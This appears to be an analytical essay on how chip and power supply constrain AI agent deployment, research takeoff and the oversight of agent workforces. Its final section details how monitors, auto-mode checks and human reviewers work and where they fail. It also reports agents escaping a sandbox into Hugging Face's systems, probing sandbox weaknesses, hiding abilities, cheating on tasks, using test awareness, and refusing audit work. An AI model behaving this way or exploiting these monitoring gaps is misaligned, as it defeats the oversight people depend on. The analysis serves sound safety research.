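In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo of Yale models an economy in which computers can do all the work people do and the supply of computing keeps growing. Computers take over all the work that growth depends on, and people may keep some of the rest. Wages then tend toward the opportunity cost of the computing that could replicate a person's work, which is what the same chips would earn in their best other use. No employer would pay a person much more than that, and a person who accepted less could easily find another employer.

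With the earlier figures, a day's knowledge work takes $2 to $11 of H100 time at the March price. Under Restrepo's assumptions, that would eventually be the daily wage for such work. A shortage of chips would hold wages up. If an H100-hour cost $23.50, ten times the March price, the daily wage would be $21 to $107. Cheaper or more efficient chips would lower the wage, unless people found more valuable uses for them and rents rose.

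Restrepo also finds that labor's share of income shrinks toward zero, even if wages hold steady, because the supply of computing grows while the number of people doesn't. The share is roughly the computing needed to replicate all human work, divided by the sum of that amount and the computing that exists. As a rough illustration for knowledge work alone, a billion workers correspond to 29 to 143 gigawatts of chips running all year. With 50 gigawatts of chips, workers would receive 37% to 74% of the combined income. With 1,000 gigawatts, they would receive 3% to 12%. Today's chips can't do all this work at any price, so the 50-gigawatt case shows how scarce computing is and isn't a wage forecast.

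*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) breaks work into small tasks and ranks them by how much computing a machine needs to do each one. As technology advances, machines take over increasingly complex tasks and people move to those that remain. In this model, if there is no limit to how complex tasks can get, and enough of them are very complex, people always have work and wages can rise indefinitely. If human tasks have a maximum complexity, wages collapse once machines reach it. Wages can also fall earlier if automation frees workers faster than investment creates uses for them.

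A shortage could change the order of automation given by the ranking. Employers would favor tasks that save the most in wages per chip-hour, so a simple, low-wage task might wait while they use scarce chips for a more complex one that saves a high salary.

A common objection to models of this kind is that machines need more than computing power. Plumbing or caring for a patient takes tools and a physical presence, so a person may remain cheaper even when the computing costs almost nothing. Most American jobs include at least some work of this kind. If displaced office workers moved into physical work, though, the added competition could lower its pay. Robots would eventually weaken the objection, but building each one takes materials and factory time as well as chips.

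### If work for agents runs out first

Companies could also build more capacity than customers want, and Li and Bye warn of a possible glut of agents. They think the chips shipped by the end of 2027 could earn $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. The leading developers' revenue has been growing about fivefold a year. If that continues, it will reach about $1 trillion by then, a fifth to two-fifths of what the chips could earn.

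A gap of that size would close quickly if growth continued. If revenue kept growing fivefold a year, it would take another 7 to 12 months to go from $1 trillion to $2.6 or $5.3 trillion, though companies would be adding chips in the meantime. If growth slowed to twofold a year, it would take 17 to 29 months. Developers could also cut prices to fill idle chips. Halving the price would lower their revenue by 29% if the elasticity of demand were 0.5, and raise it by 15% if the elasticity were 1.2. So if the estimates that suggest cheaper AI won't increase energy use are right, price cuts would also reduce developers' revenue.

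Demand for agents depends on what they can do as well as on their price. In a 2026 survey of 1,106 employed American adults by Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos, one in five said AI now did work they had once given to a coworker or contractor. Handing over a whole job is harder, as Epoch AI's November test of six models showed. If agents can do only a small part of each job, companies may run out of suitable tasks long before they automate half of knowledge work. Developers could still use spare chips to train new models and run research experiments.

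A glut of chips would probably do little to reduce electricity use. At 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, the power for one H100-equivalent costs about 7 cents an hour, or 3% of the March rent. Once a company has paid for a chip, renting it out is worthwhile at any price that covers electricity and upkeep, so rents could fall by more than 90% before many owners switched their chips off.

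## What compute limits imply for the speed of AI takeoff

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from matching human experts to far exceeding them and transforming the economy. Forecasts of a fast takeoff usually claim that agents will speed up AI research and then take over work across the economy. Taking over that work would need far more power than speeding up research. At the June benchmark's rates, a million agents would need about 33 megawatts of facility power on GB300 racks and about 770 on H200s. Agents matching a billion workers would need a thousand times as much. Today's leading models may need 370 to 1,900 megawatts for a million agents.

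OpenAI and Anthropic are each forecast to have 5 to 6 gigawatts of power by the end of 2026. Even at 1,900 watts per agent, each could run a million research agents on about a third of that. The world's AI chips total about 50 gigawatts, which is not enough to run a billion agents on leading models. Chip supply does little to limit how many agents work on AI research, but more agents speed up research only if there are also enough chips to run the experiments they propose.

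### Agents in OpenAI's research

The most detailed figures on agents in AI research come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). In mid-August 2026, the median member of its research organization used more than $600 of agent tokens a day at API prices, and the person at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor. Before June, they had run for fewer hours than people worked.

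Epoch AI found that this spending had recently been doubling about every month. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, read similar growth off OpenAI's chart, where the median rose from about $50 a day in April to $150 in June and $600 in late August.

These figures allow a rough estimate of power use. If a tenth of researchers use at least $7,000 of tokens a day and another 40% use at least $600, the average is at least $940. The earlier price-based method, with its corrected inputs, converts a dollar of tokens into about 0.3 kilowatt-hours. Each researcher's agents would then use 280 kilowatt-hours a day, which is 12 megawatts around the clock for every thousand researchers. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, so its agents were using about 0.6% of its power for every thousand researchers.

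Spending can't keep doubling every month for long. If power use doubled along with it, a thousand researchers' agents would go from needing 12 megawatts in mid-August 2026 to needing 5.5 gigawatts by about May 2027, which is all the power OpenAI was likely to have at the end of 2026. Growth will have to slow before then unless the energy used per dollar of tokens falls nearly as fast as spending rises.

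The 3.1 agent-workdays measure how long the agents ran, which is a poor indicator of how much research they did. Over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote. Each researcher also ran more experiments, though OpenAI notes that its computing power had grown too.

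Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate is based on ratings from Anthropic's own models. People still led about three quarters of the work, so a shortage of human attention could slow research even with plenty of agents.

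### The AI 2027 forecast

Romeo Dean's April 2025 compute forecast for the AI 2027 scenario describes how a research takeoff might happen within one company. In the forecast, the leading developer has 15 million H100-equivalents by late 2027 and uses 6% of them, about a million, to run a million copies of a superintelligent model, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person.

The calculation assumes that the company has designed its own inference chip, about 60 times the size of an H100, with 17.8 terabytes of fast memory. A model with 10 trillion weights takes up 5 terabytes. Dean reserves some of the remaining memory, leaving 11 terabytes for caches. With 20,000 tokens of context, each copy needs 25 gigabytes of cache, so one chip can serve 440 copies at 45 tokens a second each. Spreading the model over ten chips and serving only ten copies raises the speed to 1,350 tokens a second each.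 A thousand chips could run 440,000 copies at the slower speed or 1,000 at the faster one.

The forecast uses a point between these extremes and assumes that better algorithms shrink the model to 2 trillion weights by the end of 2027. Its detailed table lists 600,000 copies running at 430 tokens a second, which together would write only about 40% as much text as the million copies in its summary. At the forecast's 550 watts per H100-equivalent, a million copies would draw 550 watts each, which is plausible for a leading model but low for such high speeds. On a GB200 rack, an agent writing 290 tokens a second draws about 1,440 watts, including overhead.

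Dean's forecast assumes a context of 20,000 tokens, about a sixth of the median in the coding sessions that Zhu and colleagues recorded. But it also assumes much larger caches than current models need. Kimi K2.6 stores 119,000 tokens in about 4.2 gigabytes, a sixth of what Dean allows for 20,000. A superintelligent model might need larger caches than Kimi K2.6, but the short context alone is no reason to reject the estimate.

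The hardware part of the forecast has held up well so far.

| | AI 2027 forecast for 2026 | Current estimate for the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips worldwide, in H100-equivalents | 40 million | 42 million running, 53 million sold |
| Leading developer's chips, in H100-equivalents | 4 million, average for the year | About 5 million at the end of the year |
| Spending on AI data centers | $600 billion | Close to $1 trillion |
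| Power for AI data centers | 29 gigawatts | About 50 gigawatts |

Power use was higher than forecast mainly because Dean assumed 700 watts per H100-equivalent, while OpenAI's reported capacity implies about 1,100. If the 2027 figure is too low by the same proportion, a million copies would need nearly a gigawatt, which is still a small part of the power the leading developer would have.

Dean calls his estimate of how the company divides its chips a best guess. In it, training falls from 40% of the chips in 2026 to 20% in late 2027, while research experiments rise from 6% to 35%, because experiments become the bottleneck once agents provide plenty of labor. For the same reason, the share used to run research agents rises only from 4% to 6%. Because the company's total computing power also grows, researchers have about 22 times as much for experiments in late 2027 as in 2026.

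Epoch AI's account of 2024 casts doubt on that increase. It concluded from media reports that most of OpenAI's computing power that year went to experiments rather than final training runs or serving users, whereas Dean put experiments at 4%. Part of the gap probably comes from definitions, since Epoch AI may count as experiments many runs that Dean counts as training or data generation. But if experiments already use more than half of a company's chips, their share can't double. Experiment compute would then grow only 4- to 7-fold by late 2027, mostly through new chips.

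### Why experiments could limit research

In early 2025, Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argued that AI developers are short of computing power for experiments, not short of researchers. It quotes a Google DeepMind researcher's guess that the Gemini program would go about five times faster with ten times the computing power. At that rate, the speed of progress is proportional to computing power raised to the 0.7. If the exponent on labor is the remaining 0.3, a thousand times as many researchers using the same chips would speed up progress only eightfold.

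Agents also run on chips that could run experiments. Inference Magazine argues that if an agent's ideas are only as good as those of the best human researcher, the developer should run no copies. The strength of this argument depends on how much computing power the agents need. A million agents on an efficient open model would use less than 1% of a 5.5-gigawatt company's power, too little to matter. On a leading model they would use 7% to 35%, which could exceed the 10% that Inference Magazine guesses goes to experiments. Agents can also save researchers time even if their ideas are no better, for example by finding bugs, and OpenAI evidently considers that worth some of its chips.

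Economists describe this trade-off with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. In Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, the effective research input is

(γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here K is research computing, L is labor (human or AI), and γ sets the weight of computing. If the elasticity is above 1, enough labor can make up for scarce computing, but if it is below 1, fixed computing caps research no matter how much labor there is. The table shows how much research input grows when labor multiplies and computing stays the same, with γ set to 0.5 for illustration.

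| Elasticity | 10 times the labor | 1,000 times the labor |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | 330 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times |
| 0 | No change | No change |

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between computing and labor, using data on how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between the two from 2014 to 2024. If a company shifts strongly toward computing when it gets cheaper relative to wages, it can evidently use computing in place of employees. The price of computing fell steeply over the period and the companies bought far more of it per employee, which gave an estimate of 2.58.

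Their other version of the model measures computing by the number of experiments a company can run near the scale of its largest AI models. Those AI models grew so fast that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even as the price of each operation fell. Companies still put a growing share of their spending into experiments, as they would if people could not replace experiments. The estimated elasticity of substitution between the two was −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero.

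The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, one per company per year, and the staff counts include people outside research. Whitfill and Wu also had no yearly figures for research computing. Based on a report about OpenAI in 2024, they assumed that every company always spent a third as much on it as on training, which makes the number of frontier-scale experiments constant by assumption. They warn that the estimate near zero "could be badly wrong". But if the simpler version were correct, adding the size of training runs to the regression should not have changed the result, and it changed it completely.

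The difference matters for whether AI research could accelerate by itself on a fixed stock of chips, often called a software intelligence explosion. In Whitfill and Wu's model, algorithms improve at a rate of

A^φ × (research input)^λ

where A is the quality of the algorithms, φ measures whether new ideas get easier or harder to find, and λ is at most 1 and allows for duplicated work. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers. If σ is above 1, progress accelerates without limit when φ + λ is greater than 1. If σ is below 1, the research input hits its ceiling, and acceleration requires φ alone to be above 1. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, because a human team of constant size would then already produce an explosion.

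The review *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) finds that the first condition may well hold. It cites Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r, the usual name for λ/(1 − φ), which range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three areas of AI research. A value above 1 means growth in research labor outpaces the rising difficulty of new ideas. But the review calls the evidence on computing mixed. An explosion seems impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to frontier training runs, and nobody knows whether they do. Small experiments need little computing power, but their results may not hold at large scale.

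*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models when AI labor can replace human labor in research, but acknowledges that its model does not show when a shortage of experiment or training compute would stop an intelligence explosion. Its results are therefore not evidence against an experiment bottleneck.

### Limits on parallel work

Even with plenty of chips for experiments, a million agents may not be able to divide the research among themselves. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that repeating research is mostly worthless, while a factory that makes the same product twice has twice as much to sell. Doubling the number of researchers helps only if they can find different useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results.

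Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, gives the example of a robot factory trying to double its productivity. No number of engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. AI research also has steps that must happen in order. Some computations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones, and researchers need the results of one experiment to design the next. More chips let researchers run more experiments at once but don't shorten any single one.

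Most growth models assume that doubling research effort always speeds up progress by the same proportion. Trammell adds a ceiling on how much effort researchers can use at once. The ceiling rises with better tools for dividing and coordinating work, such as software that manages teams of agents. If it rises at least as fast as research effort, the usual predictions of an explosion still hold. If it rises more slowly than effort but faster than the technology the research is improving, the explosion still happens but takes longer. If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without causing continued acceleration.

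Agents should be easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment logs. Trammell expects this to produce a large one-time gain. But copies of one model tend to share the same biases, so a thousand of them may explore fewer ideas than a thousand people. There are almost no measurements of how these effects change the number of agents that can usefully work in parallel. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents a fixed problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, and recording the group size at which extra agents mostly duplicate work.

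A developer that runs into this ceiling can use fewer, faster agents, as AI 2027 assumes, but they need more power to produce the same amount of text. A leading developer could easily supply even the 5.5-fold increase in the earlier GB200 example. Faster agents spend less time thinking between experiments, but they still must wait for the experiments to finish.

### Getting more from each experiment

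Agents could ease the shortage of experiment compute by choosing experiments better. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests this on eight machine-learning problems, such as selecting training data or fine-tuning a model. A "Researcher" decides which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. A separate coding agent, the same for every Researcher, writes and runs the code. Each attempt gets 40 hours on one H100. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two per problem, and used the best human attempt at each problem as the baseline.

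A model's score is the chip time the best experts need to reach a result divided by the chip time the model needs. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it needed less than half the experts' chip time. The best models' score had doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. At that pace, better choices of experiment would be worth as much as a 16-fold increase in computing power after a year, far more than the three- or fourfold annual growth in what OpenAI and Anthropic spend on chips.

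The models' final results, regardless of chip time, have improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. Both trends can hold if extra chip time improves results only slightly, because a small gain in quality is then equivalent to a large reduction in chip time. If so, the score's rapid growth overstates how quickly the models' research is improving.

The problems are also much easier to work on than frontier research. Each has a clear score that takes minutes to compute, and none needs more than one chip. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, two models' scores fell by half or more, though the drop was not statistically significant with so few problems. They also found no component that was new to the literature in 540 of the models' official submissions or in about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs. Human submissions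 were no more inventive, so short problems of this kind may not require new ideas.

The test measures only the ability to choose experiments one after another, which is probably scarce if Trammell's argument is right. A model that needs half as many rounds finishes in half the time on the same hardware. But the result is little evidence of whether thousands of agents could divide up a large project.

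Jaffe and Sherburn put their growth rate into two existing models of AI progress. In the AI Futures Model, made by the group behind AI 2027, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. The chance that choosing better experiments would by itself make progress accelerate without limit rose from 51% to 88%. They call these extrapolations naive because the calculation assumes that their measurements on one chip carry over to frontier research, including the choice of which problems to work on.

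The other model, from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham et al., 2026), treats labor, experiment compute, inference compute and training compute as separate possible bottlenecks. It estimates that AI falls short of making algorithmic progress self-sustaining, but this leaves out the gains from choosing experiments better. With those gains included, progress becomes self-sustaining across most of the paper's plausible range if AI directs all the experiments and no research money goes to people. If people still take a third of research spending, progress is self-sustaining only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending. Claude led 26% of research at Anthropic in August, which is far from full automation.

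In December, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years, and that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train. In a forum post, backslashN (2026, *backslashN's Shortform*) added that this figure includes the later stages of training, though a reply pointed out that the largest models could have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models. AI 2027 had assumed that a model finished in February 2026 would take 4 × 10^27 operations to train and that its successor would take 2 × 10^28.

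If frontier models take so little computing power to train, experiments at that scale need less of it than Whitfill and Wu's pessimistic version implies. A developer with 5 million H100-equivalents could give a tenth of them to experiments. At 40% of their rated speed, those 500,000 would complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about six days, or about 60 such runs a year. That weakens the argument that experiments must outgrow the available computing power as models grow. Computing power would still be scarce, since researchers would probably like to test far more than 60 ideas a year at full scale, and Kaplan calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

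The evidence makes a large speedup of AI research plausible on chips that one company already has, and the agents would use a modest share of the power. The size of the speedup is very uncertain. A thousandfold increase in research labor could double the pace or multiply it by hundreds, depending mostly on σ and on how well agents can divide the work. Nobody has measured either at the scale of a frontier laboratory.

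### How long power could slow an economy-wide takeoff

With 20% of the world's AI computing power and leading models, agents could do 1.6% to 8% of knowledge work across the economy during office hours at the end of 2026. If their capacity grows by a factor of 2.6 to 4.6 a year, they could do 4% to 37% by the end of 2027. By the end of 2030, the lowest starting share and growth rate would give them enough capacity for 73% of the work, and most combinations would give them more than enough for all of it.

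Inference Magazine cites an influential analysis of takeoff speeds in which AI goes from being able to do 20% of human tasks to all of them in four years. The supply of chips could roughly keep up with a takeoff of that length for knowledge work, but not with a one-year takeoff that started now. Power therefore mainly limits takeoffs that are faster than the buildout.

The length of the delay depends on a few assumptions. The table shows how many years after the end of 2026 agents could have enough computing power to do all the work of a billion knowledge workers. The first three rows assume that agents work office hours and use 20% of the chips.

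| Assumption | Capacity grows 4.6-fold a year | Capacity grows 2.6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Leading models use as much energy per workday as in 2026, apart from better hardware | 1.7–2.7 | 2.6–4.3 |
| Better software cuts that energy to a tenth | 0.1–1.2 | 0.2–1.9 |
| Larger models or extra work raise it tenfold | 3.2–4.2 | 5.1–6.7 |
| Agents get 60% of the chips and work around the clock | 0–1.0 | 0–1.6 |

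A tenfold change in the energy needed for a day's work moves the date by 1.5 to 2.4 years in either direction. The speed of AI research matters most to the rest of the economy through its effect on this energy use. If agents find much more efficient ways to run models, they shorten the wait for chips without new data centers. If developers instead use the progress to build larger models that reason for longer, the wait could stay the same or grow.

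Fast research could also take chips away from customers. In AI 2027, the share of the leading company's computing power that serves outside users falls from 28% in 2026 to 13% at the end of 2027, because research becomes a better use of it. Thirteen percent of 15 million H100-equivalents is about 2 million. At 0.9 to 4.5 H100-hours per workday-equivalent, those chips could do 10 to 52 million workday-equivalents a day, which is 2% to 8% of what a billion people do. Other developers would serve customers too, but if they also put research first, economy-wide automation could stall while the most advanced models improved quickly.

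Chip supply could also get tighter for the leading developers, which have been growing partly by taking a larger share of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI thinks that share may get much larger within a few years, which would tie their growth more directly to total chip production. If a takeoff began then, these developers would have less computing power left to take over from others.

Companies may take longer to adopt agents than chipmakers take to supply the chips. Electricity took nearly four decades after the first commercial power station opened to overtake steam in American industry. In early 2025, before agents did much of their current work, Inference Magazine forecast that AI would add 3 to 9 percentage points to annual economic growth in the near future, which is well short of explosive. But if adoption takes ten years or more, power will rarely limit it, except during temporary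 shortages like the one in early 2026.

Power matters most if very capable agents arrive soon, companies adopt them at once, and each workday of agent labor keeps taking as much energy as it does with today's leading models. Suppose superintelligence arrives in late 2028, the median date in the AI Futures Model when it uses Jaffe and Sherburn's growth rate. If agent capacity has grown 4.6-fold a year, a shortage of chips would delay the automation of all knowledge work by at most about ten months. If it has grown 2.6-fold a year, the delay would be between nine months and about two and a half years.

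## How much oversight a large agent workforce would need

Overseeing a large agent workforce takes both people and chips. People must review the behavior that automatic checks flag and redirect agents that go wrong, and the checks run on chips that could otherwise run more agents. Both needs grow with the amount of work agents do, so they could limit deployment even after chipmakers catch up with demand.

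### How many reviewers

Suppose 100 million agents each do one person's work, a tenth of the world's knowledge work in total. Each agent has a 0.1% chance a day of raising a flag, and a person takes 30 minutes to review one. Then

reviewers = agents × flags per agent per day × hours per review / hours in a reviewer's day

which comes to 100 million × 0.001 × 0.5 / 8 = 6,250 full-time reviewers, or one for every 16,000 agents.

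Agents that work faster than people probably raise more flags per day, because they do more work. An agent that works five times as fast as a person does five workdays' work in eight hours, and 15 if it runs around the clock. The table shows how many reviewers 100 million agents would need if flags rise in proportion to the work done.

| Flags per workday of agent work | One workday per agent per day | Five | Fifteen |
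|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 625 | 3,100 | 9,400 |
| 0.1% | 6,250 | 31,000 | 94,000 |
| 1% | 62,500 | 310,000 | 940,000 |
| 10% | 625,000 | 3.1 million | 9.4 million |

If the amount of work stays the same, faster agents don't change how much oversight is needed, because fewer of them can do the work and they raise the same number of flags in total.

The formula also assumes that reviewers are always busy. A company with 1,000 agents would get about one flag a day, which would take half an hour to review. But keeping one person on call around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or more than four full-time employees. Small companies would probably leave reviews to their AI provider or to a contractor that serves many customers.

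OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents gives a rough idea of how often real agents are flagged. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, reported about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity in five months from tens of millions of agent runs, or one alert per 10,000 to 100,000 runs. Many of the alerts came from deliberate tests. If a run lasts about 4.3 minutes, the average request length that Zhu and colleagues recorded, an agent fits about 110 runs into eight hours and raises an alert on 0.1% to 1% of days. If a run lasts a whole workday, the rate is 0.001% to 0.01%. An alert on 0.1% of days is therefore a reasonable assumption, but the true figure could be ten times higher or a hundred times lower.

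The flag rate also varies by model. OpenAI reports that in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for higher-severity misbehavior as the company's Sol model. Reviewing half as many flags would take half as many reviewers. However, a model can draw fewer flags because it behaves better or because it is better at recognizing tests, and OpenAI lists test awareness among the limitations of its evaluations.

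### How often people step in today

Most human involvement with agents is ordinary steering, which takes far more labor than reviewing flags. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in OpenAI's research organization needed an intervention. An AI classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

A workday-equivalent contains one or two tasks of that length, so agents would need at least 0.5 to 1 interventions per workday-equivalent. If each intervention takes ten minutes, 100 million agents would need the equivalent of 1 to 2 million people intervening full time. That is 170 to 330 times the number of flag reviewers in the example, but only 1% to 2% of the labor the agents replace. The employees who assigned the tasks would do most of this work as part of their jobs.

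People also seem to be stepping in less over time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions with Claude Code and other companies' agents that run on Claude. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The longest stretches of uninterrupted work (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, but the median stayed at about 45 seconds, so most use was still a quick exchange between a person and an agent.

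People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, that share is over 40%, but users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns instead of 5%. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Claude stopped to ask questions more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

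The same study found some human involvement in 87% of tool calls on very simple tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Complex tasks have more steps, and approving every step is impractical, so people check this work less closely even though it is more likely to go wrong.

### What human review catches

Having people approve every action works badly, though in theory it is the most thorough form of oversight. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In a controlled test by Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks without knowing what the study measured. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Anthropic's automatic check, called auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands.

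Reviewers also got worse as a session went on. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had no project of their own at stake, so people may do better on real work. Users do look harder at bigger decisions, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual actions. That suggests a person's time is better spent on a few important choices than on many small ones.

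Each of the 6,250 reviewers would see only 16 flags a day and have half an hour for each, but if nearly all the flags turned out to be harmless, their attention would probably fade as the testers' did. The number of harmless flags depends on the false-positive rate, the share of ordinary behavior that a monitor wrongly flags.

*How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) tested AI auditors on agent logs that METR's human reviewers had labeled. The strongest auditors caught nearly all attempts to cheat on a task and about 80% of cases where a model hid its abilities, while wrongly flagging 5% of harmless logs. If 100 million agents worked each day and 0.1% of their days contained misbehavior, an auditor that caught 80% of it and wrongly flagged 5% of harmless days would find 80,000 real cases a day and raise about 5 million false alarms. Reviewing all these flags would take about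 317,000 people, and only one flag in 63 would be real. Cutting the number of reviewers to 6,250 would require a false-positive rate of about 0.02%, which is 250 times lower.

Monitors get closer to that rate by working in stages. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a fast first check that answers only yes or no, followed by a slower one that reasons about whatever the first flagged. The first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions, and the second cut that to 0.4%. Two such reductions in a row would lower a 5% rate to about 0.01% if the stages made their mistakes independently, which is unlikely when the same model runs both. Adding a stage also lets more real problems through. Of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, the first stage missed 6.6% and the two together missed 17%.

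Even a 0.4% false-alarm rate would produce too many blocks for people to review. An agent that makes 1,440 tool calls in eight hours, the benchmark pace, would have about six wrongly blocked. Instead of sending every false alarm to a person, Claude Code returns most blocks to the agent, which usually finds another way, and calls in the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

The table compares how much human labor different review policies would require if 100 million agents each did one workday's work a day. The review lengths are illustrative, except in the last row.

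| What people review | Times per agent per day | Minutes each | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags, at the example's rate | 0.001 | 30 | 6,250 |
| Everything an AI auditor flags, with 5% false alarms | 0.05 | 30 | 317,000 |
| Interventions on long tasks | 0.5–1 | 10 | 1–2 million |
| False alarms from a two-stage check | 6 | 1 | 1.2 million |
| Every irreversible action | 11.5 | 1 | 2.4 million |
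| The agent's whole record | 1 | 750 | 156 million |

The fifth row uses Anthropic's estimate that 0.8% of the tool calls on its public API are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The last row assumes that a 20-million-token workday contains about 250,000 tokens of new text, which would take a person about 12.5 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Reading everything an agent reads and writes would take longer than doing the work.

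Reading only a random sample of records would take less labor. If people fully read the records of 10,000 randomly chosen agent-days a year and 0.1% of all agent-days contained misbehavior, they could estimate that rate to within about 0.06 percentage points. This would take about 60 people working full time, whether there were 1 million agents or 100 million. Hall and Thompson similarly find AI auditors useful for estimating how common bad behavior is but not reliable enough to catch nearly every case. Sampling would also miss a rare catastrophe.

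### The cost of investigating an incident

Investigating a serious incident takes much more work than a 30-minute review. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested on their hacking skills escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. METR's investigators had about 1,300 transcripts to study, many of them millions of tokens long, and the agents had also left about 1.2 million file fragments on a message board they had set up.

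METR used AI agents to read the material. Hall and Thompson report that this cost about $400,000 and that OpenAI had to raise METR's usage limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. The cost was about $300 per transcript, 15 times that of a 20-million-token workday at the earlier blended price of $0.99 per million tokens. Investigating each of the 100,000 daily flags in the example at that price would cost $30 million a day, about 1.5% of the cost of running the 100 million agents, so money would not be the main obstacle. METR warned that its AI agents were often unreliable, and that GPT-5.6 Sol tended to accept the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

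When Hall and Thompson tried Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 as auditors, both models refused to review the logs, though a different prompt might have worked.

### Monitoring overhead

Automatic checks use chips that could otherwise do the work being checked. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts monitoring overhead at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, though this varies a lot between workloads. OpenAI introduced the expanded monitoring system in August 2026, after the Hugging Face incident. It covers all reinforcement-learning runs and evaluations in which models at least as capable as Sol use tools, and all other use of Astra with tools inside the company.

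The system works in stages that get more expensive as they go:

1. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it writes.
2. When they notice something suspicious, other models read the agent's actions and whatever reasoning is available. They look for unauthorized access, data theft, destructive behavior and attempts to defeat safeguards.
3. If these models find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. Staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and otherwise they should pause the activity.

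According to the outline of OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), by October the company had split the middle stage into review by a model, investigation by an agent and a fuller automated investigation.

A rough calculation shows why the overhead might be about that large. An agent re-reads its context at every step, but a monitor can read each piece of new text just once. At $5 per million input tokens, reading the 250,000 new tokens in a 20-million-token workday costs $1.25, about 6% of the roughly $20 cost of the work itself. Three readings, or one reading followed by a lot of reasoning, would cost close to 20% as much as the work. OpenAI's figure covers training runs as well as ordinary agent work, so it may not apply exactly here.

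Checks can use less computing power if they cover less text. Anthropic's auto mode doesn't check routine actions such as reading files or editing the project's own code. It also ignores the agent's explanations and the results of its tool calls, partly so that the agent can't talk the checker into approving something. But checking one action at a time can miss a plan carried out over many. OpenAI describes a long-running model that spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox so that it could upload its work to a public code site. Earlier models had given up. OpenAI concluded that checking individual actions is no longer enough for agents that run for hours or days, which means monitors have to read longer records.

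Monitoring could also get more expensive for a given level of confidence because frontier models are becoming harder to oversee. The UK AI Security Institute reported this trend in December 2026 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*.

The table shows how much power agents would need, including monitoring, to do all the work of a billion knowledge workers during office hours. It assumes that power use grows in proportion to computing. The 50% column illustrates a future in which monitoring needs more computing.

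| Case | Gigawatts without monitoring | With 20% overhead | With 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro on GB300, short contexts | 33 | 39 | 49 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro on GB300, long contexts | 140 | 170 | 210 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro on H200, short contexts | 770 | 920 | 1,160 |
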